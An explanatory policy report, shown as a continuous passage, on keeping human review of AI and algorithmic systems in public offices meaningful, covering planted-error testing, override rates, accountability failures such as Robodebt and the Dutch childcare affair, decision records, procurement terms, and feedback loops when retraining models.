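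Citations are popular, but the evidence that they help is limited. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exact quotations from policy documents, but they were still studying whether these improve accuracy. Earlier work they cite found that citations increase people's trust in an answer, which helps if the answer is right but does harm if it is wrong. Officials also need the time and motivation to read the citations. An office can check whether they do by recording how often they open the source before they approve.

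The EDPS would also display a confidence score with each output. Gosciak and colleagues caution that scores may not improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. The office should show scores only after checking them against its own closed cases, because an uncalibrated score is worse than none. There is limited evidence that general warnings about software errors help, and they may make people distrust correct advice as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* similarly concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce the opposite tendency to reject machine advice, so an office has to measure both.

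### Planting known errors

Accurate software makes review harder in one respect, because officials rarely see a mistake. If the software is right 98% of the time and an official reviews 24 cases a day, they will see a wrong output about once every two days. After a few weeks of approving nearly everything, the official may stop looking for mistakes.

The EDPS recommends planting errors regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as the test doesn't harm their performance or any member of the public. An office could take closed cases in which the software was wrong, change the names and put them in the ordinary queue. Someone outside the team would keep a list of the planted cases so that none of them leads to a real letter or payment. Officials should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

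Suppose a team receives 20 planted errors in a month and catches 14. Its estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If the team gets the same results each month for six months, the range narrows to about 61% to 78%. The office should pool several months of results before it judges a team, and more before it judges one person.

A test that plants errors for officials to catch also needs to plant correct outputs that look odd, such as a refusal based on an unusual but valid rule. Otherwise an official could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Comparing officials' decisions on both kinds of case shows whether they can tell correct outputs from errors or are just becoming more suspicious.

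The Los Angeles experiment worked in much the same way, since the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. It shows that planted errors can measure the quality of review. It did not test whether planted errors keep officials alert over months of work. An office that adopts them for that purpose should compare its team's catch rate with that of a similar team that sees planted errors less often.

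### Protecting time and authority

Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. An office could likewise point its reviewers to the software's known weaknesses, as long as random checks cover the other cases.

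The EDPS recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and keeping operators free of other tasks while they review. An official who needs 15 minutes a case and has six hours for review can do 24 cases a day. If the office sends 40, each gets nine minutes, and the official will probably not open the attached documents. The limit has to hold on busy days, so the extra cases must wait or go to someone else. For emotionally demanding decisions, the EDPS also recommends breaks long enough to protect judgement.

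Officials with enough time may still not overrule a system because, as the EDPS notes, they fear the consequences if it later proves right. An office can reduce that fear by writing the power to overrule into the job description and by judging officials on the evidence they had at the time. The EDPS would also let operators halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. An official who sees three strange suspensions in one morning, for example, could then stop the afternoon's batch.

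Britain's school exams in 2020 show what happens when reviewers lack this power. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The screen can also weaken an official's authority. If approval takes one click and disagreement takes a form and a supervisor's signature, tired officials will approve. The EDPS asks for override buttons that are easy to reach. Requiring a short reason for either choice would make both equally laborious and leave a record for a colleague to examine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* offers some support for this, citing earlier research which found that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

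Officials also need to know when to overrule the software. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, participants asked for better guidance on this, and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A council could tell its staff to overrule when a document contradicts the output, when the software has used an out-of-date fact, or when the claimant has explained something that no record contains. A general feeling that the claimant is dishonest should not be enough, because it lets the reviewer's prejudices into the decision.

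For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS recommends that at least two people review the case independently, with a set procedure for settling disagreements. If each reviewer misses 30% of the machine's errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of the errors will get past both. But reviewers who read the same persuasive wrong answer are likely to miss the same errors. At least one of them should therefore decide without seeing the machine's output or the other's view.

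### What override rates can and cannot show

Many offices will judge their reviewers by the override rate, the share of outputs that officials change. They can't safely infer rubber-stamping from a rate near zero or independence from a higher one, as the table shows using four imaginary offices with 1,000 cases each. The table assumes that officials who overrule a wrong output always replace it with the right one.

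| Office | Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 10 | 9% | 30 |
| B | 100 | 9 | 81 | 9% | 172 |
| C | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1% | 100 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 2 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's officials find most of the software's errors, while B's overrule it at random and leave more errors than it made. C and D both have an override rate of 1%. In C, officials approve almost everything and their review achieves nothing. In D, the software makes few errors and officials catch nearly all of them.

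Real reviewers can resemble office B. The Los Angeles caseworkers disagreed with poor chatbots about as often as with excellent ones. The Commission's participants overruled often, yet the generic system shifted their choices towards men. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair system partly to favour applicants they already preferred. A manager who saw only the number of overrides might have mistaken them for independent judgement.

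A high rate may also mean that the software is bad. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in use until someone fixes it. Office A's officials are doing well, but each month they have to correct 80 errors that a better model might not have made.

The EDPS suggests override frequency and the rate at which officials detect errors as performance indicators. Making override frequency a target would be a mistake, because staff could reach a required rate of, say, at least 5% by changing harmless details or overruling outputs they have no reason to doubt. Better measures are the share of wrong outputs that officials correct and the share of right ones that they overturn. The office can estimate both from planted cases and from a sample of finished cases that experienced colleagues decide afresh. The EDPS gives sampling 10% of decision logs as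 an example, and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

Override rates are still useful as a warning sign. If the rate falls from 9% to 2% in a month when nobody has changed the software, the officials may be overloaded. If cases are assigned at random and one official overrules 1% while another overrules 15%, at least one of them probably needs help. The office should also break the figures down by group. If officials overturn 12% of refusals for citizens and 4% for foreign residents, someone has to find out why. They may have a good reason, such as a difference in the software's errors.

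### Keeping skills in use

All of these measures depend on officials who could decide the case themselves, and that ability may fade if the machine always assesses the case first. Direct evidence from public offices is scarce, and the best-known warning comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the aid found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, and spotting a growth on a video is a different skill from applying a benefit rule.

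The EDPS recommends periodically testing operators without the system and rotating them between tasks so that review does not become a habit. An office could have each official decide one day's cases a month before seeing the machine's output. At 24 cases a day, a team of ten would produce 240 unaided decisions a month. If their accuracy slips from one quarter to the next, the office can schedule more practice before the loss affects its reviews. The practice would also help staff do the work by hand if a supplier withdrew its model, as happened with Fable in June 2026.

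New recruits need more than occasional practice. An official who decided claims for ten years before the software arrived can check its answers against that experience, but a recruit who starts by approving its drafts may never learn to recognize a bad one. The office can have recruits decide closed cases from the file, compare their decisions with those of experienced officials, and review live outputs only once they can find errors planted in test outputs. This takes longer than having them review live outputs from the start, and a manager who bought the software to save on training will be tempted to skip it.

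## Keeping officials and agencies answerable

Even a careful reviewer will miss some wrong decisions. A claimant who loses benefits because of one needs someone to explain the decision, someone independent to judge it, and action on that judgement, such as back-payment or a software fix. Supporters of human involvement often treat an official's signature as if it guaranteed all three.

### What a signature provides

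Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an official or agency and a forum, such as a court, ombudsman or parliament, that can question and judge them. The forum need not impose consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman usually can't force an agency to correct a mistake, but parliament can put pressure on the minister. Publishing information is not enough by this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

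If the official signs the suspension for the claimant whose pay appeared to double in March, the claimant has a named person to ask, but that person may not know why the software proposed it. A tribunal can judge the decision but has no evidence of which documents the official opened. If the tribunal finds a mistake, the agency knows whom to discipline, but the people who bought the software or set its threshold may never hear about the case.

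London councils increasingly designate one officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system, according to LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*. This designation does little by itself, because the officer still needs the authority, time and independence for a meaningful review. Managers control most of those conditions, so they should be accountable for them.

### Who gets the blame

When an automated system fails, people may blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology, by leaving the blame with an operator who had little control over it.

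One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed "human error". A presidential commission found systemic faults but also stressed that the equipment had been good enough.

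A benefits official could also be unfairly blamed for approving a mistaken suspension of benefits on a day with forty cases, when the screen left out the payslip. Elish studied industrial and transport accidents and did not measure how often operators are unfairly blamed, so the comparison is a warning rather than a prediction about public offices.

The opposite worry is that everyone blames the machine. In the Arkansas home-care case, nobody on the state's staff could explain the algorithm's cuts. Rystrøm and colleagues note that even hand-coded rules, which are easier to trace than a trained model, spread responsibility because programmers decide in advance what officials used to decide case by case. An agency can use both excuses for one mistake, telling the claimant that the system made the decision and the press that an official failed to follow procedure.

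One response is to move responsibility up to the people who choose, buy and configure the system. If a manager lowers the review threshold to clear a queue and 80 more errors a month go through, no caseworker has seen those cases, and only the manager can explain them. Zerilli, in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, also looks to those who make procurement decisions to prevent overreliance. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights finds that technology companies are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and argues that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm.

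The argument for naming a decider is that institutions without one are good at evading blame. If a board approved the purchase, the IT department installed the software and a supplier suggested the threshold, each can truthfully say that someone else made the crucial choice. The department can then apologise without any individual facing consequences.

Finland has found a way to meet both concerns. Its constitution makes officials personally liable for how they use public power. In 2019, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority's automated decisions had no proper legal basis and that it was unclear which official was responsible for them. Since May 2023, an agency that wants to automate decisions has had to issue a formal deployment decision first. The statute, reproduced by the compliance-software company Cyberday, requires this document to give the legal grounds,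 list the supporting papers, and state who took the decision and when. The agency must issue a new one if a change means it has to reassess those grounds, and must keep each one for at least five years after it retires the system. One example is KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), which covers statements that jobseekers receive at the start and end of a job search.

However, the law covers only automated decisions that follow rules written in advance. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, explains that the law does not count a decision as automated when software drafts it and an officer finalises it. An agency could therefore give every caseworker drafts written by a language model without issuing a deployment decision. It should issue one anyway, because somebody still chose the model and should be answerable for that choice.

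With named people at each level, an office can match the blame to the choice that caused the harm.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The official had time to read the payslip and ignored it | The official |
| The official had nine minutes for a fifteen-minute case | The manager who set the workload |
| A wrong approval went through because someone had lowered the threshold | Whoever authorised the change |
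| Nobody tested the software on local cases | Whoever signed the deployment decision |
| The supplier changed the model without notice | The supplier to the agency, and the agency to the claimant |

The Finnish legal scholar Hirvonen draws on safety research to ask whether accountability could rely less on sanctions and more on learning from mistakes, sharing knowledge and compensating people. This approach suits honest errors, since officials who expect punishment will hide their mistakes, but it works much less well for a senior official who hides legal advice.

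### Three failures

From 2015, Australia's welfare department looked for overpaid benefits through a scheme known as Robodebt, which divided people's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, was treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they earned nothing, and so appeared to owe money. The department then left them to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

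Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher and more public court, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on other people. By the time the government abandoned the method, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Claimants had a forum that could question and judge the department, but its rulings had no consequences beyond each case. It took until July 2023 for a royal commission to set out what individual ministers and senior officials had done.

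In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake. A risk model helped select applications for checking, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the flagged files, but the system gave them no reason for a high score. Parents who asked for their own files received pages of blacked-out text.

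Explanation was therefore missing at two levels. The highest administrative court also failed as a forum for accountability, because it accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but the same prime minister led the next one. The resignation was a visible consequence, but it did not by itself return any family's money.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud accused nearly 40,000 people, with an error rate of 93% (Ho, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluation as Due Process*, 2025). If that rate held for all of them, about 37,000 accusations were false. The state sent claimants questions through online accounts that many had stopped using, and it could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. It then took money from wages and tax refunds. Many people did not learn of the accusation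 in time to contest it, and no official had to justify it before the state collected. Michigan's highest court confirmed only in 2022 that they could sue the state for damages.

Requiring an official's signature might have stopped many of Michigan's accusations. It would have done much less in the Netherlands, where officials already checked the flagged files, or in Australia, where the method was unlawful.

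Ho and colleagues argue that, at this scale, due process cannot depend on the few claimants who sue, and that agencies have a legal duty to evaluate their systems. They do not treat human decisions as a safe baseline. In nearly half of food-aid denials in 2023, American states made the wrong decision or failed to give adequate notice. Federal rules reserve eligibility decisions in that programme for civil servants.

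### The duty to ask whether the system works

English law already requires a public body to find out enough before it decides. Huq argued in December 2026 that this duty covers the AI system as well as the facts of the case.

The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before term began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace the schools. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select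 pupils without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq applies the same reasoning to software. If an AI output materially influences a decision, the authority should have made reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is required depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the output. Huq draws on *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case in which the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly advises councils that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

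The courts explained the limits of the duty in *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III. The choice of what to ask and how far to pursue it is mainly the authority's. The court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, so the missing information has to be central to the decision. A claimant does not win by showing that another inquiry would have been sensible.

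Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is enough. He argues that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because the system's reliability becomes central once an authority relies on its recommendations.

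Their disagreement would matter most when a council had some evidence for its decision, but perhaps not enough. A council that bought a fraud-scoring tool on the basis of a brochure, without testing it, would struggle to defend the decision on either view. If it had instead tested the tool on 50 old cases and found four errors, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Testing 500 would have been wiser, but a court applying the ordinary standard would probably let the decision stand. A court following Craig's approach could ask whether 50 cases were enough when families might lose their homes. His view fits such high stakes better, though judges would have to assess statistical evidence that they seldom see.

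Huq is proposing how courts should apply the duty, not reporting a ruling on AI. The duty also helps only people who find out that software was involved and can afford to go to court. If they win, the court will normally send the decision back to the authority, which may reach the same result after inquiring properly.

Two older rules support the duty. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that whoever the law gives a power to must normally exercise it themselves, so if a computer in effect makes the decision, a court might treat that as unlawful delegation. Zerilli adds that officials who defer to a system too readily may be unlawfully fettering their discretion, that is, binding themselves in advance instead of considering each case.

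In September 2023, Estonia's Supreme Court ruled on software that had registered tree-felling permits without notifying the public. An environmental group said the software could not assess nesting birds. The court held that the duties to investigate and to inform the public are the same whether an official or a computer decides. The authority must ensure that the data are accurate, complete and up to date, and a person must take part if the technology can't meet the legal requirements.

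An authority can do most of this work once for each system. It would keep the full test results and give caseworkers a page on what the software tends to get wrong, such as irregular wages. Caseworkers then only have to check whether a case involves one of those problems.

### What to keep for each decision

None of these forums can judge a decision that the office can't reconstruct. For each one, it should keep:

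- the inputs as they stood on the day, because databases change
- the version of the model, its instructions and any threshold
- the sources the software retrieved, with their dates
- the output, exactly as the official saw it
- what the official changed, and why

Here is how a record might look for the claimant whose pay appeared to double.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to suspend benefit, case 04417, 14 April 2026 |
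| Inputs | Payroll record: $2,400 paid in March. Payslip received 8 April |
| Software | Model version 3.2, instructions version 18, deployment decision 2026/3 |
| Source retrieved | Rule 14(2): monthly income limit of $1,800, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Output | Suspend; confidence 91% |
| Reason for referral | Every proposed suspension goes to an official |
| Official | Officer 212. Saw the output at 10:04, opened the payslip at 10:07, decided at 10:15 |
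| Final decision | Do not suspend |
| Official's reason | "Payslip covers February and March. Rule 14(3) counts wages in the month earned, so March income is $1,200." |
| Person responsible for the system | Head of Benefits |

Besides protecting the officer, the record shows that the software found the income limit but missed the next paragraph of the same rule. The people who maintain the software therefore need to repair its retrieval, and a better model might not have helped. Had the officer approved the suspension after twenty seconds without opening the payslip, an investigator could check how many cases the officer had to clear that day before deciding whom to blame.

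Writing reasons for decisions is a greater burden than storing the records. At 2 MB a case, 100,000 cases take up 200 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. If each set of reasons takes a minute to write, an officer with 24 cases a day spends 24 minutes on them, or nearly 7% of a six-hour reviewing day. An office could save some of that time by requiring full reasons only where the decision harms someone or departs from the AI's output, though it would then lose some evidence about careless approvals.

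Such records can also do harm. They gather sensitive facts in one place, and a manager could use the timings to discipline slow officers, which would push everyone towards quick approval. The office should limit who can see the records and tell staff how it will use them.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

A claimant can't challenge software they have never heard of. Even when an agency discloses that it uses a system, Crick (2026) points out in *Human rights in the loop*, a general account of how the system works may not help someone understand what happened in their own case. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* notes that British benefit claimants already have a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal against. That right doesn't guarantee that the explanation will be useful.

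A letter that says only "Our records show a change in your circumstances" gives the claimant nothing to correct. A useful letter would state that the payroll record shows $2,400 for March against a limit of $1,800, and that software compared the two figures and an officer approved the result. It would also state that a payslip covering more than one month would change the decision, so the claimant could settle the matter by sending one.

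The appeal should go to someone who has not seen the AI output, so that the same wrong answer does not mislead a second official. The office would withhold the output, the confidence score and the first decision from the appeal official until they have reached a provisional view. The claimant should be able to see the output throughout, since they may want to argue that it is based on someone else's wages. At 15 minutes each, 50 appeals would take 12.5 hours.

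Few people appeal, so a fair hearing does not protect most of those affected. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly suspends payments to 1,000 people, and 50 of them appeal and win. If the office corrects only those cases, as Australia's did, the other 950 remain without their money. If the office keeps proper records, it can find and reopen every suspension that used the same rule and model version. Victoria Collins, a British MP quoted in Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), is right that the burden of finding harmful systems should not fall on individual members of the public.

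### Public registers

Registers let people look up a system before it harms them. Britain has a common format for public bodies to describe their algorithms, and a recent entry describes a system at the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Drawing on that entry, *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that caseworkers now receive each referral with an AI-written summary on top. The system uses three models and handles about 1,200 cases a month. The service has published no figure for the system's accuracy.

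Officials still make the decisions, so without the register the public might not have known about the summaries. But a month after publication, Illingworth had not seen them reported anywhere else. The entry provides transparency but not yet accountability as Bovens defines it, because no forum is required to read it, ask for the accuracy figure and act on the answer.

An entry would be more useful if it named the person responsible for the system and gave the test results, the number of decisions a year and the share that people overturned on appeal. Somebody must also be required to check it. Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026) proposes periodic audits, mandatory incident reports, separate authorisation for each use and sunset clauses, under which permission to use a system expires. Sunset clauses look especially helpful because the agency has to switch a system off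 if nobody is willing to sign for it again after three years.

### Contract terms

An agency can't keep records or publish test results that its supplier refuses to hand over. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities, five of which could not build AI systems themselves. Vendors knew far more about the products than the cities did, and staff felt they had little leverage to demand more. Cities could acquire cheap and free tools without the usual checks, which apply only above a certain price. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller ones probably have even less bargaining power.

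A contract for software that influences decisions about people should therefore give the agency:

- the complete logs of its own cases, in a format it can read without the supplier's software
- the right to test the system on its own cases, before purchase and afterwards, and to publish the results
- notice of every change to the model, and access to the old version until the time for appeals has passed
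- permission to show technical evidence to courts, auditors and the people affected
- prompt reports of faults that other customers have found
- a share of the supplier's liability for faults that the agency could not have detected
- all its records when the contract ends

Suppliers will resist some of these terms, particularly those on liability and publication. A single town may have to give way, so towns do better to agree on standard terms and buy together. British public bodies have more bargaining power than they tend to use. According to Open Rights Group, they have about 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. An agency should apply the same terms whatever a tool costs, and should not use free tools in casework if they come without those terms.

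### What running the model locally adds

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can do much of what is on that list without a supplier's permission. It can log every input and output and keep each version of the model for as long as appeals last.

Keeping the model version fixed does not guarantee that the agency can reproduce a decision. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same case file can produce a different answer on a second run. Fixing the random settings helps, but small differences in hardware or in how the server groups requests can still change the result. The stored output is therefore better evidence of the original answer than a re-run. Re-running is useful for testing whether a change to one fact, such as the claimant's nationality, changes the answer.

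An agency that holds its own logs can also alter or delete them. To reduce the temptation, it could send a digital fingerprint of each day's records to the national audit office, which could later detect any change without reading the files. Running the model locally also leaves the agency with fewer people to share the blame. If its own staff picked the model, wrote the instructions and set the threshold, no supplier has to answer for those choices, and the agency has to name the people who made them.

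Having a model's weights also does not explain its decisions. A tribunal could receive the entire model and still not learn why the model proposed to suspend a particular claimant. Australia's income averaging was simple arithmetic that anyone could follow, and the department fully controlled it.

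## Feeding corrections and results back into the system

When an agency reverses a wrong suspension, it helps one claimant, but to prevent the same mistake for others it has to fix the cause, which may be the software or the rule the software applied. Feedback in a closed loop comes in three kinds, and the flooded street provides an example of each.

| Feedback | On the flooded street | When it arrives | What it can improve |
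|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' edits | An official rewrites the road-closure notice | Within minutes | The software's wording and some of its facts |
| Later outcomes | A resident complains again, or an inspector finds the drain still blocked | After days or months | The software's predictions and the city's choice of response |
| Changes to policy | The city cleans the drain more often | After months, if at all | The cause of the floods |

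In their Macao proposal, Cheong and colleagues ask departments to change their policies, but they train the model only on officials' edits. They call this the "core value" of having people in the process.

### How edits become training data

Each edited draft gives the agency a case, the software's draft and the official's final version. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to train on them:

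- Imitation treats the final version as the right answer.
- Preference training makes the model more likely to write the official's version than its own draft.
- Cost training counts how much the official changed and rewards drafts that need fewer changes.

Suppose a draft letter opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" and gives a claimant 14 days to appeal when the law allows 30. The official corrects the deadline and adds the claimant's name. Cost training treats the greeting as the bigger mistake because the official changed more words there, although only the wrong deadline could keep the claimant from appealing.

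In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues got the best results by training several models in different ways and shifting towards whichever one users edited least. They assume that edits are reasonably good because the person editing needs the result. Someone writing their own email does need it, but an official who fails to correct a wrong deadline loses nothing, and may not know the right one.

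Cheong and colleagues write that corrections make the knowledge base grow, but fine-tuning leaves the stored documents unchanged. If the 14 days came from an outdated page, the software will keep retrieving that page until somebody gives it an end date.

### What the edits leave out

Officials can edit only the answers they see. In the Macao design, the software answers routine questions by itself, so the training data would come largely from cases involving complaints, legal questions or upset residents. If the software gave wrong instructions for renewing a bus pass, no official would see the answer and correct it.

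Officials also miss errors in the drafts they do see. Suppose the software drafts 1,000 letters, 100 of them wrong, and officials correct 60. The other 40 go out, and the system stores them as approved answers.

| | According to the edits | According to an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 60 | About 100 |
| Wrong letters sent | None | About 40 |
| Share of errors that officials caught | Unknown | About 60% |

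For the independent check, experienced officials could decide 200 of the 940 unedited cases again without seeing the letters. They would typically find eight or nine errors and estimate about 40 in all, although the true number could be between about 20 and 80.

Imitation teaches the model to repeat the 40 errors, and cost training scores them as perfect. With preference training, the model learns nothing from them, because an unedited draft has no second version to compare it with. Preference training is therefore the safest of the three here, but it can't correct the errors.

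The next round of training can make the problem harder to see. If the model stops making the 60 errors that officials caught but keeps making the other 40, officials will make no corrections, even though one letter in 25 is still wrong. A manager who judged the system by its corrections might well decide that the letters no longer need review.

Officials' edits also mix legal corrections with changes of style and personal habit. One official corrects a fee, another changes "must" to "should" to sound polite, and a third deletes the paragraph about appeals because it leads to more appeals. A model trained on these edits learns all three as improvements. An office can ask officials to mark each edit as law, fact or style, and have a colleague check a sample. Corrections of law should go to whoever maintains the store, and corrections of fact to whoever keeps the record. Only edits that follow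 the office's agreed style belong in the fine-tuning data.

### Outcomes that the system has influenced

The software can help cause the outcome it predicted, so outcomes may be no more objective than edits. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record shows a correct prediction. A benefits office could make a wrong prediction look correct in the same way if it closed a claim early because the software predicted that the claimant would never send the documents.

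Adam and colleagues simulated yearly retraining on hospital records, assuming that every false alarm was followed by the outcome it predicted. The models got worse at predicting what would have happened without them, but their scores against the recorded outcomes could stay stable or improve. This is a worst case, because doctors would overrule some of the false alarms.

Correct predictions cause the opposite problem. Suppose software warns that 50 drains will block, and crews clean them all in time. The records now show 50 drains with warning signs and no floods. A model retrained on those records may learn that the signs are harmless, and the city may then stop cleaning the drains that most need it. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* describes this as a general problem with replacing a score that people already act on.

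The loss from retraining may be small at first. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied a system that warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient may be about to deteriorate. They examined 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining reduced the model's ability to rank patients by risk by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated.

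Colacci and colleagues suggest leaving patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate out of the retraining data, since the alert may have helped prevent the deterioration. A city could likewise leave out the drains it cleaned after a warning. At the least, it should record each cleaning beside the outcome, so that whoever retrains the model can tell drains that stayed clear without cleaning from those that cleaning may have kept clear.

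### Records that send inspectors back to the same streets

An agency's records also depend on where it looks. Ensign and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show this with a simple model of two areas:

1. The police pick one past crime record at random.
2. They send the day's patrol to the area it came from.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, they add a record for that area.
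4. They repeat this the next day with the longer list.

Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Splitting patrols in proportion to crime would send about 48% to A and 52% to B. But in the model, B eventually gets all the patrols, because an area can gain records only on days when the police are there. The table shows the next 100 patrols once B has 70% of the records.

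| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 30 | 70 |
| Crimes found | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Share of new records | 28% | 72% |
| Records kept after the correction | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Share after the correction | 48% | 52% |

Without a correction, B's share of new records is higher than its share of old ones, so B will get still more patrols. To correct this, the police discard records in proportion to patrols. B received 70% of the patrols and A received 30%, so the police leave out 70% of the crimes that patrols found in B and 30% of those found in A. The remaining records match the real difference between the areas.

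The correction can't help an area that no longer gets any patrols, and it works only if the police know which records came from patrols and which from residents. Residents' reports slow the feedback but don't stop it, and they are a reliable guide only if people in both areas are equally likely to report crime.

Complaint-driven inspections can follow the same pattern. Suppose a quarter of the flats in both halves of a city have dangerous wiring, but residents in the north complain four times as often. The city sends 80 inspectors north and 20 south, and each checks one flat at random. They find 20 dangerous flats in the north and five in the south. Software that learns from these totals will rate the north four times as dangerous and keep sending inspectors there. Discarding 80% of the northern findings and 20% of the southern ones leaves four in each half, which correctly shows that the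 two are equally dangerous.

Real inspectors go to flats that people have complained about, so they find more faults per visit than they would if they chose flats at random. Discarding records can't correct for that. The city still needs some random visits, and should mark their results so that whoever retrains the model can give them more weight.

### When the problem itself changes

A model can also go out of date because the world changes, which engineers call drift. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that used prescription records to predict fatal drug overdoses in Pennsylvania. The model had learned from records for 2018 to 2021 and did well in tests on past data. The researchers mapped its predictions and showed them to 11 officials from three county health departments.

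The officials liked the map but doubted the data. Deaths had shifted from prescription drugs towards illegal opioids and stimulants, and one official said "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago". Another pointed out that some of the people at greatest risk get no prescriptions, so the records don't include them. The study did not measure whether these problems made the tool less accurate, and no department had used it in its work. Other research has found that prescription records still help predict overdoses from other drugs.

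Retraining would fix only part of such a mismatch. A retrained model could account for the growing use of prescribed stimulants, which appears in the prescription records. But even weekly retraining on these records would not add people who have no prescriptions. To include them, a health department would need other sources, such as ambulance call-outs.

The local officials knew about the change from their own work. An agency should therefore regularly ask its frontline staff what has changed and who is missing from the data, in addition to tracking the error rate in its random checks. Outcomes such as deaths or appeals can take months to reach the records, and by then the model may have been wrong for a long time.

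### When the measure replaces the aim

Feedback can also mislead because people work towards the number the agency measures. New York's 311 hotline passes complaints about illegal parking to the police. In 2021 a police chief told the city council that officers were closing the average report in under 90 minutes, an hour faster than the year before, according to Streetsblog's *Amid Multiple Investigations, NYPD Defends Its 311 Response at Council Hearing* (2021).

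The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Finds Flaws and Makes Recommendations for Improvement* (2024) reports that police closed nearly a quarter of parking complaints within 20 minutes. To test whether police acted on complaints, the department filed its own about misused parking permits. Police took no enforcement action on any of them and did not respond at all to half.

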